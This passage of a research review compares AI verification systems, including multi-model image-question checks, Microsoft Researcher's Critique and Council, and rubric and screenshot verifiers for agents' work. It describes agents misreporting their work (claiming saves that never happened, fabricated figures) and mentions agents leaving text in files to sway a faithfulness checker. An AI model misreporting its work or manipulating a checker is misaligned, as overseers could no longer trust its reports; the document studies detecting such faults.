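3. The system accepts the answer if all three models agree and every pair has matching evidence. Each box must overlap one of the other model's boxes by more than 0.4, measured as the shared area divided by the total area. The small text model must also judge the two claims compatible.
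4. Otherwise, each vision model sees the others' answers and evidence, looks at the image again and gives a new answer.
5. If this doesn't settle the matter, the system takes the most popular answer that at least two models support with matching evidence. If there is none, it takes the most popular answer.

Suppose all three models say that the lighthouse door is red, but one of them has drawn its box around a red lifebelt beside the door. A vote would accept the answer at once, while EAGLE would trigger another check.

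The next table gives results on six benchmarks for EAGLE and other ways of combining the same three models. DART uses visual tools, such as object detectors, when the models disagree.

| Method | Average accuracy | Vision-model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.28% | 1 |
| Debate, then a judge decides | 69.08% | 5.3 |
| Debate, then a vote | 69.64% | 4.3 |
| DART | 70.15% | 5.3 |
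| EAGLE | 72.69% | 4.1 |

Combining different models through debate and a vote scored 3.4 points higher than the best single model, and EAGLE added another 3.1. The results don't include a plain vote on the models' first answers, so it is unknown how much the debate itself helped. Judging by the call counts, which leave out the small text model, about 36% of questions went to a second round.

The boxes account for EAGLE's lead over debate. On four of the benchmarks, EAGLE averaged 80.7% with the boxes and 77.5% without them, while debate with a vote averaged 78.0%. Removing the first step, which tailors the instructions, lowered EAGLE's average almost as much as removing the boxes. Replacing the last step with an ordinary vote lowered it by only 1.4 points.

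Wang and colleagues illustrate the second round with a question about a backpack. Qwen3-VL answered "white" because it had included a nearby chair, then corrected itself to "gray" after seeing the others' boxes. The other two models had answered "gray" from the start, so a simple vote would also have produced the right answer.

A second round can also lower accuracy. When the team sent every question to a second round, including those with full agreement, average accuracy on the four benchmarks fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. This change affected only questions that EAGLE would have accepted at once, so unless the drop was chance, revising them made more right answers wrong than it corrected. Accuracy also fell when the team allowed more than one round of revision. The paper's main results don't include a count of right answers that became wrong.

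### Enough evidence before an answer

EAGLE's models give their evidence and answer together, whereas *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) delays the answer until a critic accepts the evidence. The system, from Google DeepMind, uses one model in two roles. The Locator cuts out the parts of the image that seem relevant. The Critic receives the question, the image and the cut-outs, and decides whether the cut-outs are sufficient. If not, it describes what is missing and the Locator searches again, for up to ten rounds. The Locator answers when the search ends.

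The main test was V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.8% |
| Locator alone | 89.2% |
| Locator, with a Critic that reads its reasoning | 87.2% |
| LOCI | 92.7% |
| Direct answer, with the correct regions supplied | 98.2% |

Hiding the Locator's reasoning from the Critic raised the score by 5.5 points, or about ten questions. When the Critic could see the reasoning, it sometimes approved the wrong region because of the Locator's explanations. MARCH relies on a similar separation, but its paper doesn't compare results with and without it.

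Choosing the best of ten attempts did not produce the same gain. It scored 89.0% and used about 36,000 tokens per question, compared with 3,700 for LOCI and 330 for a direct answer. The Critic's share of LOCI's token use is unclear, because the paper gives the Locator's usage as 9,500 tokens in one table and 950 in another. The paper doesn't report the number of model calls, or how many questions LOCI got wrong that a direct answer got right.

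These results also raise doubts about one of EAGLE's six benchmarks, which uses the same questions. Qwen3-VL-32B alone scored 27.8% in EAGLE's test, while a larger Qwen3-VL scored 80.1% in Bousselham and colleagues' test. Model size is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two teams may have posed or marked the questions differently. Without this benchmark, EAGLE's lead over debate with a vote falls from 3.1 points to 2.7.

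LOCI's Critic can still mistake one object for another. In a crowded street scene, the Locator mistook a dark, box-like structure for a pillar box, the Critic approved the cut-out, and the final answer was wrong. Running several Locators at once reduces the risk of getting stuck on the wrong region. Accuracy on V* rose to 96.0% with eight Locators and a single Critic, and using sixteen Locators did no better.

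## Reviewing finished reports and agents' work

The image questions in the previous section have short answers, but a research report or financial model contains many figures and statements, and its reviewer has to catch omissions as well as errors. Microsoft already offers this kind of review to some customers but has published only overall quality scores. Three research teams have compared AI reviewers' verdicts with people's and counted both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

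### Critique and Council in Microsoft's Researcher

Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report. A Microsoft employee announced Critique on 30 March 2026 in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). With Critique, one company's model drafts the report and another company's model reviews it. According to Microsoft's support page, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it.

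1. GPT plans the task, searches repeatedly and writes a draft.
2. Claude reviews the draft. It checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a reliable source and a precise citation.
3. Claude writes an improved version, which the user receives.

Claude is therefore a critic that revises the draft, and the user never sees a verdict on it. Using a second company's model may help, because the tests on medical images found that models tend to accept their own errors.

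In Council, announced at the same time, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each research the question and write a complete report. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds, without revising either. If one report gave the lighthouse's height as 34 metres and the other as 43, Council should point out the conflict and leave the reader to settle it, whereas Critique would deliver a single report with whichever figure Claude had accepted.

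Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields that researchers from Perplexity and universities published in February 2026. A judge model, GPT-5.2 in this test, grades each report against criteria written for that task. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the DRACO paper, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Microsoft also reports the lead as 13.88%, which is relative to Perplexity's score and implies scores of about 57 and 50.

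The two products differ in many ways besides the review, so the 7-point lead doesn't measure the review's effect. gauravanand also compared Researcher with and without Critique. With Critique, factual accuracy rose by 2.58, presumably in points. The gains were larger for breadth and depth of analysis (3.33) and presentation (3.04), which have more to do with editing than with verification. The overall improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields, all except academic questions and "needle in a haystack" questions.

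The test did not include a version in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so how much the second company's model contributed is unknown. GPT-5.2 may also have favoured text from its own model family, as the FACTS judges did. This could have widened the lead over Perplexity's system, which ran on Claude.

Microsoft's announcement and support page don't give a false rejection rate, which for a critic that rewrites reports would be the share of correct statements it deletes or weakens. The critic might do this when a draft cites a correct statement imprecisely. The gain in factual accuracy is a net figure, so the critic could still be making many of these errors.

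Critique is available through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, to customers whose administrators allow Anthropic's models. In August 2026, Microsoft's roadmap entries for Critique (*RM558538*, 2026) and Council (*RM553213*, 2026) still listed both as "in development".

### Counting wrong rejections in rubric grading

Graders often assess long work with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well automated verifiers apply rubrics. AI agents had completed 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet, that take a banker about five hours on average. The rubrics contained 2,464 criteria in total.

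Two practising bankers independently judged every criterion and agreed on 92.1%. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. In the final labels, 1,633 criteria were met and 831 were unmet.

The team's verifier, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the finished files, runs code and decides what to inspect. Archipelago, an existing verifier, extracts the text of the files that changed and has a model judge each criterion from that text. The table gives the average number of errors per pass through all the criteria. Most of the counts are calculated from the differences and F1 scores that Dücker and colleagues report.

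| Verifier | Model | Met criteria rejected | Unmet criteria accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Gemini 3 Flash | 111 (7%) | 115 (14%) | 0.864 |
| Archipelago | Gemini 3 Flash | 156 (10%) | 98 (12%) | 0.852 |
| Gandalf | GPT-6.1-Sol | 266 (16%) | 22 (3%) | 0.849 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4 | 156 (10%) | 37 (4%) | 0.892 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4 | 394 (24%) | 71 (9%) | 0.765 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the two verifiers' F1 scores are too close to tell which is higher, but Archipelago wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria per pass than the other verifier (95% interval 20 to 67). It also accepted fewer unmet criteria, though that difference could be due to chance.

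Changing the model inside Gandalf had a larger effect. GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly accepted 92 fewer criteria than Gemini 3 Flash but wrongly rejected 155 more. Again, there was no clear difference in F1, and balanced accuracy was about 90% for both. Which model is better depends on how the grades are used. If they serve as rewards in training, a false acceptance can teach an agent to produce faulty work. If the agent has to redo whatever the verifier rejects, false rejections waste effort and put correct work at risk.

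Errors add up over a long rubric, as they do when a long answer is split into claims. If faultless work were checked against 100 criteria, Gandalf would wrongly reject it on about seven with Gemini 3 Flash and 16 with GPT-6.1-Sol.

GPT-5.4 improved Gandalf but made Archipelago worse. In Gandalf, it removed 78 false acceptances and added 44 false rejections. In Archipelago, it removed only 27 false acceptances and added 238 false rejections. One possible explanation, which the team didn't test, is that GPT-5.4 rejects whatever it can't confirm, and extracted text, like a caption, leaves more unconfirmed.

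Results from a second set of tasks fit that explanation. In these tasks, agents managed calendars, bookings and messages, so many criteria depended on what the agent had done in an application. With Gemini 3 Flash, Archipelago wrongly rejected 80 of the 160 criteria that people judged to be met, while Gandalf wrongly rejected six.

Adding written guidance on banking conventions made Gandalf stricter but barely changed its F1 score. It marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught slightly more unmet criteria, but more of its rejections were wrong.

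These counts depend on the senior reviewer's labels being correct. The two bankers had disagreed on about 195 criteria, close to the 226 errors Gandalf made with Gemini 3 Flash, so some of those errors may be debatable. The team also tested only one piece of work per task, so the error rates could differ for agents that make other kinds of mistakes.

### Evidence before a verdict

Gandalf lists the evidence for each verdict, but no separate check confirms that the evidence supports the verdict. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) adds this check in a verifier called SAURON.

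In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies that it has done so. One criterion is that the Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data.

1. An investigator model searches the saved files and the log of the agent's actions. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each finding as a claim, together with the exact location of its source.
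3. The system retrieves the source from that location. A program checks exact claims, such as a stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a *faithfulness checker*, a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited material.
4. If the source is missing or doesn't support the claim, the system returns the claim with a reason, and the investigator can revise it.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, which the system accepts only if verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the criterion is unmet.

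MARCH's Checker, by contrast, does not see the claim.

To measure the checker's contribution, the team removed it. The system still had to retrieve each cited source, but it accepted interpretive claims without checking whether the source supported them. On 860 test decisions, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.93 and the cost fell by 34%. Removing the exact checks as well didn't lower F1 further. The paper gives no margin of error for this test and doesn't report how much of the loss came from false acceptances and how much from false rejections.

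SAURON's F1 fell by 0.15 when it could read the saved files but not the action log, five times the loss from removing the faithfulness checker. Giving the investigator the whole log at once, instead of letting it search for relevant parts, raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost.

The main test covered 100 tasks by a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria. Two people graded each criterion and agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, SAURON marked 21 unmet criteria as met and 44 met criteria as unmet, compared with 43 and 78 for Gandalf. Gandalf did not receive the action log in this test, though it had one in the banking test, so part of SAURON's advantage may come from having more evidence.

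In 14 of the 21 errors that look like false acceptances, SAURON reported a violation where people saw none. The criteria in those cases describe bad behaviour, such as changing a subscription without permission, so "met" counts against the agent. In another 34 cases, SAURON rejected ordinary criteria by reading them too literally. For example, one criterion required the next billing date for Amazon Prime, and SAURON rejected "May 22" because the year was missing.

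Excessive strictness therefore explains 48 of the 65 disagreements. In 62 of the 65, SAURON and the annotators disagreed about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Clearer criteria might correct these cases, but more evidence checking would not.

Ordinary tasks are also a weak test of whether a verifier trusts the agent too much, since the agent's account is usually true. Sanayei and colleagues therefore built 637 pairs of task records, each with one record that contains a planted fault and one that doesn't. In some of the faulty records, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final files.

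| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the full action log | 74% | 7% |

Without the log, Gandalf could barely tell the faulty records from the sound ones. On the ordinary tasks, however, it had scored an F1 of 0.90 even on criteria about the agent's actions. It could often infer those actions from the final files or the agent's reply, but this inference fails when the reply is false. Even with the log, Gandalf did no better than chance on the missing saved values, while SAURON made no errors on them. A verifier has to compare the log with the files to notice this fault.

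The planted faults follow templates the team wrote, so they may be easier to find than real ones. The test also doesn't cover agents that have learned to mislead SAURON, for instance by leaving text in a file to influence the faithfulness checker.

### Comparing claims with screenshots

An agent that operates a web browser leaves a screenshot after each step. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use these screenshots as evidence in their Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric from the task alone, so the agent's actions can't influence the criteria. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.

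The verifier grades the work twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues found that a model with the screenshots could fill in support for claims the agent had made without any basis. A difference between the two grades suggests such a claim. In one case, the agent reported that a captioning method improved on earlier results by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

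The verifier sorts the relation between claims and screenshots into five categories. Three are faults and two are acceptable.

| Category | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A screenshot shows a booking calendar, but the agent reports that there is no booking system. | Fault |
| Fabrication | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot. | Fault |
| Omission | The agent names the top team in a hockey conference after checking only one of its two divisions. | Fault |
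| Supported inference from absence | No page shows a way to book online, and the agent reports that online booking is unavailable. | Acceptable |
| Visual confirmation | The agent lists female cardiologists without mentioning their gender, but their photographs support the choice. | Acceptable |

In the booking example, missing evidence can justify the conclusion because the agent has looked through the relevant pages and the business isn't commonly known to offer online booking. If the agent had opened only the home page, the same statement would be an omission. The tools in HALLMARK that flagged a reference because one database had no record of it did not make this distinction. To make it, the verifier must still judge where the evidence should have appeared.

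The team compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 browser tasks that in-house experts had labelled as successes or failures. WebVoyager's verifier checks all the screenshots together, while WebJudge selects a few. Balanced accuracy is calculated from a verifier's error rates on the successes and on the failures.

| Verifier | Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
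|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 66% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 73% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 73% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 68% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 84% |

Running the older verifiers on GPT-5.2 reduced false acceptance but sharply increased false rejection, and WebJudge became worse overall, so the Universal Verifier's advantage doesn't come only from a newer model. The paper's main result is that the Universal Verifier accepted almost no failed runs, but it also rejected about a third of successful ones.

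That balance depends partly on the model. With the rubrics fixed, GPT-5.2 accepted no failed runs and rejected 28% of successful ones, while GPT-5.1 accepted 12% and rejected 14%. Their balanced accuracy was nearly the same. A developer selecting training examples might prefer GPT-5.2, since losing good examples may do less harm than keeping bad ones. GPT-5.1 would be better for estimating how often an agent succeeds, because its two kinds of error come closer to cancelling out.

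The false rejection rate also depends on how people produce the labels. Outside annotators judged another 106 runs, first independently and then after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs they first judged successful, and 35% of those they judged successful after reading its output. They changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure.

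Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at a parcel collection point because they sounded plausible, then realised that no screenshot showed them. But a confident explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The paper's main comparison on these 106 runs uses the revised labels. This favours the Universal Verifier because the annotators never read the other verifiers' reasons.
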